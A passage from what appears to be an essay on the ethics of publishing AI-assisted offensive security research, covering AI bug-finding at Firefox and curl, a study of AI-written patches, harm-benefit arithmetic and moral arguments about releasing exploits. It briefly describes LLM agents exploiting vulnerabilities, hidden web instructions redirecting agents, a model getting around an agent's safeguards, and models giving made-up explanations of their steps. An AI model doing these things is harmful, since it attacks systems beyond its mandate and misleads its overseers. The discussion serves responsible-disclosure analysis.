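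Software flaws do well on most of these points. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw on their own, since that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in mechanical locks that a researcher published in 2003, which let anyone with one ordinary key to a building work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant replacing locks by hand all over the world. An electronic lock with a programming mistake is much easier to repair, as long as it can receive updates.

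Many misuses of AI resemble the mechanical lock. In one case that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They reasoned from examples, without measurements, and set aside the other benefits of open science.

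### Agents that no single patch stops

An attacking agent uses AI, but its targets are computer systems, so it falls somewhere between these cases. No vendor can patch the agent. The model's provider can make a central change that takes effect at once. That is close to the best case for a defender on Shevlane and Dafoe's list, but the change helps only until the user switches models.

Detection is the next possible benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that attackers who have a copy of a detector can adapt to it. Grover's developers used their own detector to filter the fake news articles the model generated, and found that the articles that got through were harder to detect. A detector that works in the laboratory may also be too expensive to run or raise too many false alarms. The same problems could affect a tool for recognising agents, although a company that monitors its own network has an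 easier job than one that has to monitor everyone's telephone calls.

General precautions should work against most agents. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) recommends secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and comprehensive logs because none depends on a particular patch arriving in time. Anthropic acknowledges that this advice is not new. Researchers who publish an agent and then recommend the same precautions tell defenders very little. They would add more by testing the agent against each precaution separately and reporting which ones stopped it.

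On balance, the case for disclosure is much weaker for an agent than for a flaw with a patch. Happe and colleagues reach a similar view, expecting the technology to favour attackers in the short term even if it eventually gives more people access to defensive testing.

### The Firefox fixes

Firefox provides some of the best evidence that research with language models can help defenders. Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Those 14 were equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

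Mozilla then built its own system for finding bugs with models. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from a typical 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423 for a single release, Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 internally, about two-thirds of them with language models and the rest with older techniques. Models therefore found roughly four-fifths of the bugs fixed that month.

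Fixing a bug does not necessarily prevent an attack. Firefox has several layers of protection, so one high-severity bug is usually not enough to take it over. Nobody knows how many of these bugs an attacker would have found. Still, Mozilla fixed real bugs, some of them 15 or 20 years old, in a program that security researchers had examined for decades.

These benefits came from finding and fixing flaws before anyone released the details, so they support using commercial models for security research but are weak support for publishing exploits. The closest Mozilla came to publishing exploits was in May, when it released a small sample of its bug reports earlier than usual, after shipping the fixes, to persuade other projects to start similar work. Crediting that release with a benefit would require knowing how many projects started because of it.

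### More reports than people to handle them

Over 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort. Most free software projects have far fewer contributors. cURL, a program for transferring data over the internet, has a small group of maintainers, although its code runs in an estimated thirty billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026), the project's lead developer, credits AI tools with prompting two to three hundred bug fixes in eight to ten months, and with finding probably a dozen or more vulnerabilities that the project confirmed and published.

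By May 2026, reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). Maintainers used to complain about AI-written reports of invented flaws, but these have practically disappeared since the spring. Reports are now mostly accurate, which makes the problem harder because maintainers cannot ignore them.

The project took all of July off from vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from it, but said he would be surprised if they had. So many people had reported flaws privately, as coordinated disclosure asks, that in late October the maintainers began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public and kept only the serious ones private. They hoped outsiders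 would share the work, and Stenberg accepted that the change gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the public flaws.

In November the curl maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once from an Anthropic scanning service they had asked to join. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one report had the problem backwards, so its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described. The project had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains the low number confirmed. But the maintainers had to read all 45 reports, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when he wrote.

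The figures for open-source software as a whole show the same difficulty. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 97, or 6%, according to a copy of its dashboard text posted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629, or 12%. The share doubled, but the number of flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. That number includes some recent reports and may include flaws that maintainers fixed without announcing it. Even so, several maintainers had told Anthropic by May that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down.

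Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but this figure presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched. Users then have to install the patch, and Anthropic's count does not include how many did. Researchers conventionally wait around 45 days after a patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it.

A research team can avoid wasting software maintainers' time, even though it can't hire more of them. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) asks reporters to make each report as easy as possible to handle. Elsewhere he recommends that a person write a short first paragraph explaining the problem, since AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines.

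### The FLAWED study of AI-written patches

If models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, perhaps models could write the fixes too. The password-manager company 1Password tested this in August 2026 in a study called FLAWED ("Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects"), which it describes in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Two commercial models, ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each made 540 attempts to patch each of six recently disclosed flaws, for a total of 6,480 attempts. The researchers varied the working environment and the instructions, some of which contained wrong information about the flaw. They excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official patch.

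Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26% fixed the flaw without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Most of these failed to close every route to the flaw. TechRadar's *Shock horror* reports that 2.3% added a new flaw and a further 2.2% did so without fixing the old one. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

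The researchers chose difficult cases. One of them, Keith Hoodlet, told Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, that they wanted severe flaws less than two months old so that the models could not have memorised the fixes. All six flaws also required changes in several parts of the code. The results therefore provide little evidence about simple repairs. The 26% figure also depends on how often the researchers gave the models wrong information, and critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. Anthropic responded that a patching system should run tests to check its work and that experts should still review the result.

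The most useful result for authors is that the models produced clean patches 31% of the time when given correct guidance on the flaw and its fix, compared with 15% when the guidance was wrong. An accurate explanation of a flaw's cause can therefore help whoever repairs it, although most attempts failed even with correct guidance.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with the argument that defenders need a published exploit to check their patches. In more than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw, the model had blocked the path to the dangerous part of the program but left that part in place. Such a patch can stop the defender's exploit but fail against a slightly different one. Attempts cost only $2.11 to $2.81 on average, but that does not include confirming that a patch is complete, which maintainers have no time to do.

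### Wider access and better preparation

The benefits authors claim most often are that their tool gives more people access to security testing and that their paper helps defenders prepare.

Language-model agents could plausibly make security testing available to organisations that now go without it. Professional testing takes a lot of skilled labour, and Happe and colleagues note that many organisations get too little security as a result. A small clinic that could never afford a team of testers might be able to run an agent for a few dollars. There is also some evidence that access leads to repairs. Anthropic reported that business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of a new product. But those customers were fixing their own code and had staff who could do it, while the clinic may have nobody to fix what the agent finds.

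Download counts can't support the claim that releasing an agent widens access to security testing, since they include attackers and people who are merely curious. A small trial could provide better evidence. Researchers might give the agent to ten organisations that have never paid for a security test, give an existing free scanner to ten similar ones, and count the flaws each group had fixed three months later. If only the scanner group fixed anything, the agent's higher benchmark score would not show that it helps such organisations. The trial matters because wider access is the only common claim of defensive benefit that depends on releasing a working tool, and a tool simple enough for these organisations is also simple enough for an unskilled attacker.

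Better preparation is easier to claim and requires publishing less. The New York team, for example, found that its ransomware caused few of the usual bursts of activity, which suggests that one of the signals security companies use may fail. Companies can learn this without access to the ransomware. The finding would count as a demonstrated benefit if a company changed its product in response and the new version then caught an attack that the old one had missed. That attack should differ from the one in the paper, because a rule that recognises only a single published sample does not protect anyone against the next version. The company should also report how many harmless programs the new rule flags.

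### Benefits asserted and benefits shown

Academic authors and companies can both fairly be criticized for asserting many defensive benefits without demonstrating them. In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had reported thousands of flaws, almost none of them patched, and expected outsiders to trust it about the details. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they would endanger users until the patches were in place. Both positions are reasonable, and together they mean that outsiders often cannot check a benefit when someone claims it.

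Later disclosure makes the defensive benefit easier to estimate. Anthropic publishes a ledger of its findings and reveals the details as each disclosure period ends. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) used the ledger to check the programme. Among flaws with both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws at the time, while the ledger listed 202 as fixed. Garrity still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws. His check suggests that authors who let a model rate the severity of their findings will probably overstate the benefit.

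It would be unfair to ask authors to prove that they prevented an attack, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. They can instead document defensive steps, such as a vendor confirming a flaw and shipping a patch, a provider changing a safeguard, or a hospital group agreeing to run a test. Before they publish, authors can usually name at least one party that could take such a step and ask what it would do with the results. If they can't find anyone who would act on the results, the benefit is speculative and they should say so.

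Defenders may also learn of the same flaws without the paper. Stenberg assumed that if cURL had not asked for the 45 reports, other people with capable models would have found the same problems and sent them in. Garrity counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. Publishing a result that is this easy to reproduce may add little risk, but it probably also adds little protection.

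In the hypothetical team's case, vendors have already patched all twenty flaws, so the main benefit has to come from owners installing the patches sooner. The success rate might persuade some of them to do so. Testers could use the four new exploits to check whether a machine is still vulnerable, but in most cases they could learn the same thing from a list of the affected versions.

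## Weighing harm against benefit and justifying the decision

Once a team has estimated the risk its paper adds and the benefit to defenders, it has to compare the two. This is easiest if the team counts the same thing on both sides, such as the number of organisations that attackers break into.

### An invented example

The program, the attackers and all the numbers in this example are invented. A research team has written a working exploit for a flaw in a program that many organisations use. If the team publishes nothing, A₀ attackers are active and each of them breaks into v organisations. If it publishes, the number of attackers rises to A₁, but a share f of the organisations fix the flaw in time, and attacks on those organisations fail. The change in the number of victims is:

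A₁ × v × (1 − f) − A₀ × v

Publication therefore reduces the number of victims only if A₁/A₀ is below 1/(1 − f). The number of organisations each attacker hits affects the size of the change but not its direction. Suppose 20 attackers would be active without the paper and each hits five organisations.

| Choice | Attackers | Organisations that fix the flaw because of the paper | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
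| Publish nothing | 20 | None | 100 |
| Publish with code | 40 | 20% | 160 |
| Publish without code | 22 | 15% | 93.5 |

Publishing the code doubles the number of attackers but leads only a few more organisations to act than publishing the paper alone. Publication breaks even at 25 attackers if 20% of organisations fix the flaw, and at 40 attackers if half do. Publishing without code results in 6.5 fewer victims than publishing nothing, a difference too small for any real estimate to detect.

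These verdicts depend on the first row's baseline of 20 attackers. If other people were about to release a similar exploit, so that 38 attackers would be active whatever the team did, silence would lead to 190 victims. Publishing with code would still result in 40 attackers and 160 victims, which is now better than silence. Publishing the code does harm if fewer than 32 attackers would have been active anyway, and helps if more would have been. Leaving out the code would also no longer be better than including it, since the paper alone would lead to 161.5 victims even if it attracted no new attackers.

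The form of release and the baseline can each reverse the decision, so a team should examine both before spending much time refining its estimate of f.

The formula also treats all victims alike. In the original example, the 20 newcomers account for half of the 160 victims. If an attack by a newcomer did only a tenth of the usual damage, the total would be equivalent to 88 ordinary victims, and publishing with code would be better than silence. But inexperienced attackers can also do more damage than experts, as the unrecoverable files in the JadePuffer attack suggest.

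Displacement could undo the benefit, because an attacker who finds that one organisation has fixed the flaw may try the next. If every failed attack moves to an organisation that is still vulnerable, publishing without code leads to 110 victims instead of 93.5, and silence is better. In this extreme case, publication cannot reduce the number of victims until attackers run out of vulnerable targets.

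The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. If attackers choose their targets evenly and nothing is published, the 15% of organisations that would fix the flaw after reading the paper suffer 15 of the 100 break-ins, and the others suffer 85. If the paper is published without code, the first group suffers none and the others suffer 93.5. The total falls, but the organisations that could not or did not fix the flaw are worse off. Many of them may be small clinics or charities without security staff. Deciding whether this transfer of risk is acceptable requires a moral argument as well as arithmetic.

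### Consequences and rights

Two traditions in moral philosophy differ on when benefits to some people justify harm to others. Consequence-based reasoning judges an action by its results and allows gains to some people to outweigh losses to others. Rights-based reasoning starts from what people owe each other, so a large benefit to one group does not automatically justify wronging another. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents cases in which the two traditions lead to opposite decisions.

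In one case, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has gone out of business, and nobody can fix the flaw. Nobody will ever exploit it, and other researchers would learn nothing new from it. The implant adds ten years to a patient's life, but some patients who heard about the flaw would refuse the implant or have it removed, and others would keep it and live in fear of an attack.

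A consequence-based researcher would stay silent about the flaw, because disclosing it can only shorten lives and frighten people. A rights-based researcher would disclose it even if most patients preferred not to know, because patients have a right to make an informed choice about their own bodies.

Kohno and colleagues assume for simplicity that there is no chance of an attack. If disclosure led to more attacks, they add, a rights-based researcher would also have to consider the rights of the people attacked. A paper about working offensive code nearly always raises this conflict, because organisations have a claim to know that their systems are vulnerable and a claim not to have researchers make them easier to attack. Warning them without releasing the exploit largely meets both claims.

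The two approaches still differ over warnings that few people will act on. If only 5% of the organisations in the invented example fixed the flaw after a paper without code, there would be 104.5 victims instead of 100. A researcher who counted victims would not publish the warning, but a rights-based researcher might, because owners are entitled to decide for themselves whether to keep using the program.

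Both approaches have versions that soften these conclusions. Kohno and colleagues treat rights as absolute for the sake of contrast, but acknowledge that some philosophers let a duty give way to a more pressing one. A strictly absolute right not to face added risk would rule out most security research. Consequence-based reasoning can also apply to general rules instead of single actions. Supporters of full disclosure argued roughly this way when they defended publishing as a general practice that puts pressure on vendors. A researcher who accepts that argument might release an exploit even if it increased the number of victims in this case, but would need evidence that vendors still respond to the pressure.

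Ethical theories come in so many versions that a researcher can decide what she wants to do and then find one that permits it. Kohno and colleagues warn against this. They want researchers to consider the ethics before deciding, and to accept that sometimes they should not go ahead. Researchers seem to have little shared practice to guide them. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 for *Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025). Papers that discussed ethics concentrated on review board approval, protecting human subjects and disclosing flaws, and seldom explained how the researchers had balanced harms against benefits. The team also interviewed 24 security researchers and found a strong wish to act ethically, but little consistency in the values and frameworks they used or the decisions they reached.

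### If someone else would do it anyway

If a team can show that its exploit would give attackers nothing new, or that another group will release the same exploit on the same day, then withholding it would protect nobody. That does not settle whether releasing it is acceptable.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the defence that "if I don't do it, someone else will" in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country should not do this work, but points out, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. A hired killer could often say the same, and most people would not excuse him. But Glover thinks the argument is very hard to refute for anyone who judges actions by their results.

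A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover rejects this reply with an argument from the philosopher David Lyons. A full description of the scientist's choice must include that an equally qualified person would take the job if he refused. The question then becomes what would happen if every scientist who was certain to be replaced took the job, and the answer is the same as before.

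He finds side effects more promising. The scientist could do useful research instead, which the person who replaced him might never have done. If the scientist refused on principle, he might influence his colleagues, and he could campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Similarly, a security team could work on detecting the attack during the weeks it would otherwise spend preparing an exploit for release.

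Glover describes one kind of side effect as a spiral, in which the number of people who do something encourages or discourages others. Each release of working code may make the next seem more normal, until reviewers expect code and authors feel obliged to provide it. A team can then contribute to future harm even if its own exploit gives attackers nothing new. But side effects are not always decisive. Glover concedes that a scientist with no influence, a large family and few other prospects might have good reason to take the job. Likewise, a little-known team with an unremarkable exploit might have little effect on what others do.

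Glover is less forgiving of people who say their contribution is too small to matter. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go without lunch again. He concludes that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) calls this the principle of divisibility.

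The principle applies well to a series of papers that each make attacks slightly more common. It has less force when any one of several papers would be enough for an attack. In that situation, a team that judges only by results has a good case if it argues that another group would have released the exploit anyway, but it must also be right about the timing. If the other group would have released the exploit a month later, the team is still answerable for a month of attacks.

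Someone might also object that the release is unfair. Suppose nine teams have withheld similar exploits, and a tenth releases its own and gets the citations. Glover accepts this kind of objection when one person's choice makes things harder for others, as when someone stops helping to push a car. The lecture notes for Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) reply that a person who cares about fairness can object even if nobody else has to work harder. The nine teams have probably lost some recognition, so they could object on either view.

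A researcher might refuse to release the weapon, whatever others do. Glover names this position after the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might dominate the world, but not through him. Glover admires people who live this way but distrusts the principle, because their refusal to do wrong themselves may harm others. He discusses a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visiting foreigner shoots the other one. If the foreigner refuses, the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

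If criminals are already selling an exploit and defenders need a copy to test their systems, a team that withholds its own copy on principle mainly protects its own record. The principle is much easier to defend when nobody needs the copy, because withholding it then doesn't harm defenders.

### When someone else chooses to do the harm

If a researcher publishes an exploit for an electronic lock, a burglar still has to choose to use it to break into a house. The philosopher Thomas Douglas, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), lists reasons why some people would give such harm less weight. They might say that the researcher only allowed it to happen, that she foresaw it without intending it, or that the burglar is the main wrongdoer and she is at most an accomplice. Douglas does not decide whether these reasons are good. He suggests giving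 them an explicit weight in the calculation, so that people can see how much they count.

In the invented example, publishing with code leads to 20 fewer victims of existing attackers and 80 more victims of new ones. To justify publishing it, the team would have to give each new victim less than a quarter of the weight it gives each victim spared. People who run the affected systems may not accept that weighting, and a team that relies on it should be willing to defend it to them.

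A team also can't discount harm merely because it depends on another person's choice, since the defensive benefit depends on choices too, such as a system owner's decision to install a patch. Anyone who discounts only the harm has to argue that the attacker's choice should be treated differently because it is wrong.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of distributed moral responsibility, which Happe and colleagues apply to attacking agents, is at the other extreme. Under this idea, everyone whose actions contributed to an outcome is fully responsible for it, whatever they intended, unless there is a reason to excuse them. The user who starts an attack would normally still bear the primary responsibility, but the developers and researchers would also be responsible. A researcher who accepted this would treat a stranger's attack with her exploit as harm she had done herself, and would release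 the exploit only if she could justify that harm to the victims.

Happe and colleagues consider it problematic to blame people for what they could not have foreseen or prevented. A reasonable middle position is that a researcher's blame depends on how predictable the misuse was and how easily she could have avoided it. If she publishes a finding and a skilled attacker spends months turning it into a weapon, she bears little blame. She bears more for publishing a complete exploit that anyone can run, because its misuse is easy to predict and she could have prevented it by withholding the code.

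### Agents whose future users and models are unknown

It is harder to predict how people will misuse an agent than an older offensive tool. Happe and colleagues argue that agents' behaviour, impact and users are all less predictable.

An agent can behave differently from one run to the next, and the model's explanation of a step may be made up afterwards. This complicates safety review before release and investigation after an accident. An agent's impact is open-ended because it pursues a general goal instead of exploiting one flaw, and hidden instructions on a website can redirect it to attack somebody else. A much wider range of people can now run an attack because it no longer requires long training, but they may lack the professional habits and ethical teaching that usually came with that training.

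Older tools could be unpredictable in one way, but limits elsewhere helped contain the risk. A fuzzer, which feeds unusual input to software to make it fail, may discover almost anything, but it only produces a list of findings. A network scanner can have unpredictable effects on the fragile equipment in a power plant, but few people can get inside to use it. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but each exploit had a known function and a person chose the target. Happe and colleagues argue that agents remove all these limits at once, and they know of no earlier class of offensive tools that did so.

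A thought experiment illustrates the problem for researchers. Someone builds an agent with the best safeguards available, which stop it from attacking systems outside an agreed test. Later, a user replaces the agent's language model, or the provider upgrades it. The new model is more capable and gets around the safeguards, although nobody has changed the tool itself. The thought experiment assumes that the maker could not reasonably have anticipated this.

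On that assumption, Happe and colleagues think the maker still contributed to the harm and may keep some duties, but deserves less blame. People who judge by actual outcomes will hold her more responsible than those who judge by what she could have known.

The assumption was more plausible in 2024 than it is now. After the improvement in Cochise, anyone who publishes an agent can expect a later model to make it more dangerous, even if nobody can predict exactly how. A researcher cannot control the model once other people have the code, so the decision to publish is probably her last chance to prevent the harm.

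Happe and colleagues want authors to test an agent with at least two models, to separate the tool's contribution from the model's. They also want a published safety review that states which actions the tool will refuse, which it cannot reliably prevent, and how someone might modify it. Tests with today's models can't show what a future model will do, but if the agent does far better with this year's model than with last year's, the safety review may soon be out of date. Happe and colleagues argue that if the tool would help attackers significantly more than defenders, the principle of doing no harm requires its makers to withhold it.

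### Precaution when the estimates are poor

The invented example gave exact numbers, which a real team would not have. Douglas shows how much can depend on a small probability with an invented case from biology. A project on a flu virus has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected result, meaning the average weighted by probability, is:

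0.5 × 5,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −2,500 lives

A researcher who followed this calculation would abandon the project, even though the vaccine is ten times as likely as the attack. If the chance of an attack were 2% instead of 5%, the expected result would be a gain of 500 lives. Nobody can estimate the probability of such an attack accurately enough to distinguish 2% from 5%.

Douglas would still calculate the expected value, but treat it as an imperfect guide. A cautious researcher might choose the option with the more certain outcome when two options have similar expected values. She might also give extra weight to the worst outcomes if people tend to underestimate their probability. Douglas notes that people may also exaggerate outcomes that affect themselves. A team that wants a publication should probably be more suspicious of a low estimate of harm than of a high one.

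Precaution matters most when the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose the team in the invented example thinks that publishing with code will lead to either 24 or 80 attackers, and that 20% of organisations will fix the flaw in either case. With 24 attackers there would be 96 victims, four fewer than if the team stayed silent, and with 80 there would be 320. If the chance of 80 attackers is more than about 2%, publication increases the expected number of victims. The team can decide against releasing the code without a precise probability, because it could hardly rule out a 2% chance.

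Withholding the code also carries risks. If 38 attackers would have been active anyway, a team that withheld it would have allowed 30 additional break-ins. A rule requiring researchers to avoid the worst possible outcome could therefore forbid both publishing and withholding.

The team can release withheld code later, but it cannot undo a release. This favours waiting if the team expects to learn something important soon, such as how many organisations have installed a patch. Waiting is harder to justify when attacks are already under way and the team has something defenders need. Precaution is also a weak reason to withhold a finding that attackers could not use directly.

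### The unilateralist's curse

Several teams may independently make the same discovery and each decide whether to release it. Its release may then depend on the most optimistic team, even if all of them are careful and want the best result for everyone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse*.

Suppose that five teams have each written a similar exploit and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each team has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial, and the teams make their mistakes independently. The probability that at least one of them releases the exploit is:

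1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 41%

With ten teams, the chance of a wrong release is 65%, even though the teams have no selfish motives and no general bias towards publishing. The four cautious teams in the first case cannot prevent the release, because one team's mistake is enough. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins and pays too much. In one of their own calculations, where a release is moderately harmful and the teams' estimates vary a good deal, four teams are enough to make a wrong release about 50% likely.

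The introduction of wild rabbits to Australia is a historical example of this problem. Many people in the nineteenth century could have introduced them, but Thomas Austin did so in 1859, expecting little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone. The simplest way is to share information and reasons with the others. If that is impossible, a team can require a larger expected benefit before it publishes, because it may be the most optimistic of the group. It can also leave the decision to the group or to an institution with the authority to make it, even if it disagrees.

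A majority vote would help a great deal in the example, because the probability that at least three of the five teams make the same mistake is only 0.9%. Requiring everyone to agree would create the opposite problem, since a single team could block a beneficial release. If each team had a 10% chance of wrongly opposing such a release, the chance that at least one would block it is 41%. A vendor with a veto over publication could cause similar harm, as the unpatched flaws of the 1980s and 1990s suggest.

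These probabilities hold only if the teams make mistakes independently. Teams that read the same threat reports and use the same models may well make the same mistake. If their judgements were identical, adding teams would not raise the chance of a wrong release above 10%, but a vote would not lower it either. A team should therefore consult people who see different evidence, such as the vendor, an incident responder and someone who runs the affected systems.

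The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action against people who invoke the curse to stop others, and the history of full disclosure gives this view some support. The curse is a reason to seek other opinions before an irreversible release, but it does not justify a vendor suppressing embarrassing findings.

A security team often doesn't know how many others have the same exploit, because teams that withhold one seldom announce it. The mathematical model leaves out this difficulty. The absence of a public exploit may mean that nobody else has written one or that several teams have withheld theirs. A coordination centre or the vendor may know whether others have reported the same flaw, and the team can ask without sharing its code.

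### A decision for the hypothetical team

The hypothetical team that tested thirty old programs still has to decide what to do with its four new exploits, and the positions discussed above would lead to different decisions.

| Position | What the team would do with the four exploits | What could change its decision |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by consequences | Withhold them if they would add more break-ins than they prevented | Evidence that most likely attackers already have equivalents |
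| Respect people's rights | Withhold them, but tell owners which versions are vulnerable | Owners having no other way to check their systems |
| Rely on replaceability | Release them if others would release the same code at the same time | Side effects on other researchers, or a delay before the others' release |
| Refuse to take part | Withhold them even if equivalents are about to appear | Nothing that other people plan to do |
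| Accept full responsibility for misuse | Withhold them unless it could justify the resulting attacks to the victims | A very large benefit that depends on the code |
| Take precautions | Wait while many machines remain unpatched | Reliable evidence that few vulnerable machines are left |
| Guard against the unilateralist's curse | Ask others with relevant knowledge, and give their judgement real weight | Broad agreement among people who see different evidence |

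The team can act without first choosing one moral theory. Releasing the exploits would help defenders little, and it would save attackers real work if the team's colleague cannot rebuild them. On those facts, the team should withhold them. Only an argument from replaceability, that others would release equivalent code just as soon, could seriously challenge that decision. To make that argument, the team would need to name those people and explain why it expected them to release the code by then.

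Publishing the success rate is easier to justify because it warns owners without giving attackers anything to run. Even a researcher who refuses to release a weapon could publish it. The team should still check whether publishing the rate might attract new attackers, because in the invented example even two more attackers offset more than half of the benefit.

The team's members should also write down what they stand to gain, which may be a publication, a degree or a reputation for finding difficult flaws. Kohno and colleagues encourage authors to state such interests openly. If including the four exploits would make the paper more likely to be accepted, that gives the team an incentive to include them, but it isn't evidence of how doing so would affect the organisations that still run the old software.

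## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

The hypothetical team has decided to publish its success rate and withhold its four new exploits. It still has to decide how much of its method to explain, whether to show the exploits to anyone outside the team, and when to publish the paper. These choices depend on each other, because a detail that would help attackers today may be harmless once most people have installed a patch, and code too dangerous to post publicly may be safe to share with one vendor.

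### Five forms of release

A paper's artifacts are the code, prompts, data and logs behind it. A team can publish its result alone or with a general description of the method. It can also release redacted artifacts, with the dangerous parts removed, or offer gated access, which limits the artifacts to people whose identity and purpose have been checked. The remaining option is to release everything.

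| Form of release | What defenders get | What attackers get | What scientists can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | A warning and a rough sense of urgency | The knowledge that the attack can succeed | Almost nothing | Readers dismiss the claim or exaggerate it |
| General description | Some idea of which defences matter | A starting point | Whether the design could support the claim | A capable model fills in what the authors left out |
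| Redacted artifacts | Traces of the attack for detection rules | Whatever the authors forgot to remove | Scores, costs and mistakes in counting | The missing part is the one in dispute |
| Gated access | Working code, if they get through the check | Nothing, unless someone leaks the code or deceives the gatekeeper | Everything, if they get through the check | The gatekeeper admits the wrong people or excludes the right ones |
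| Full release | Everything | Everything | Everything | The authors cannot take it back |

Since a team cannot undo a release, it has good reason to start near the top of the table. When the study used a commercial model, though, waiting can prevent anyone from repeating the original experiment, because the provider may retire the model before the team releases its prompts.

### A result that outsiders could not check

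*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent on 15 known flaws, nearly all in open-source software, using isolated copies of the programs. When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and had the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of them within five tries each. It succeeded in 40% of attempts, and each success cost about $8.80 on average. Without the descriptions, it exploited one flaw. Nine other models and two free security scanners exploited none.

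Newer models have far surpassed these numbers, but the dispute over what the team released is still relevant. Fang and colleagues described the agent's general design, which took only 91 lines of code, but withheld the prompt. They had shown their findings to OpenAI before publication, and OpenAI had explicitly asked them not to release the prompts. They also said that withholding such details followed good practice in security and machine learning. They offered the prompts on request, which is a form of gated access, but did not state who would qualify.

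In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) objected that Fang and colleagues had released no prompts, code or model outputs. He pointed out that their agent could search the web. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, and the official database entries for those flaws linked to them. The agent might therefore have copied exploits instead of working them out. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 only the description of one flaw, it failed because the description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. One manual attempt on one flaw proves little, but Fang and colleagues had published no records that could be used to refute him.

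A list of the web pages the agent opened would have answered Rohlf's main question, which the prompt would not, and would have given attackers very little. Repeating the runs without web search would have been better still. Before choosing what to redact, authors should identify the alternative explanation a sceptic would offer for their result, and release whatever would test it.

Fang and colleagues themselves could not tell why another team's agent had performed much worse than theirs, because its details were not public. They guessed that the prompt made most of the difference. If so, the prompt was what other scientists most needed, but it would also have saved attackers the most work.

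### Mythos Preview and the sealed reports

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model generally. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that a main reason was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

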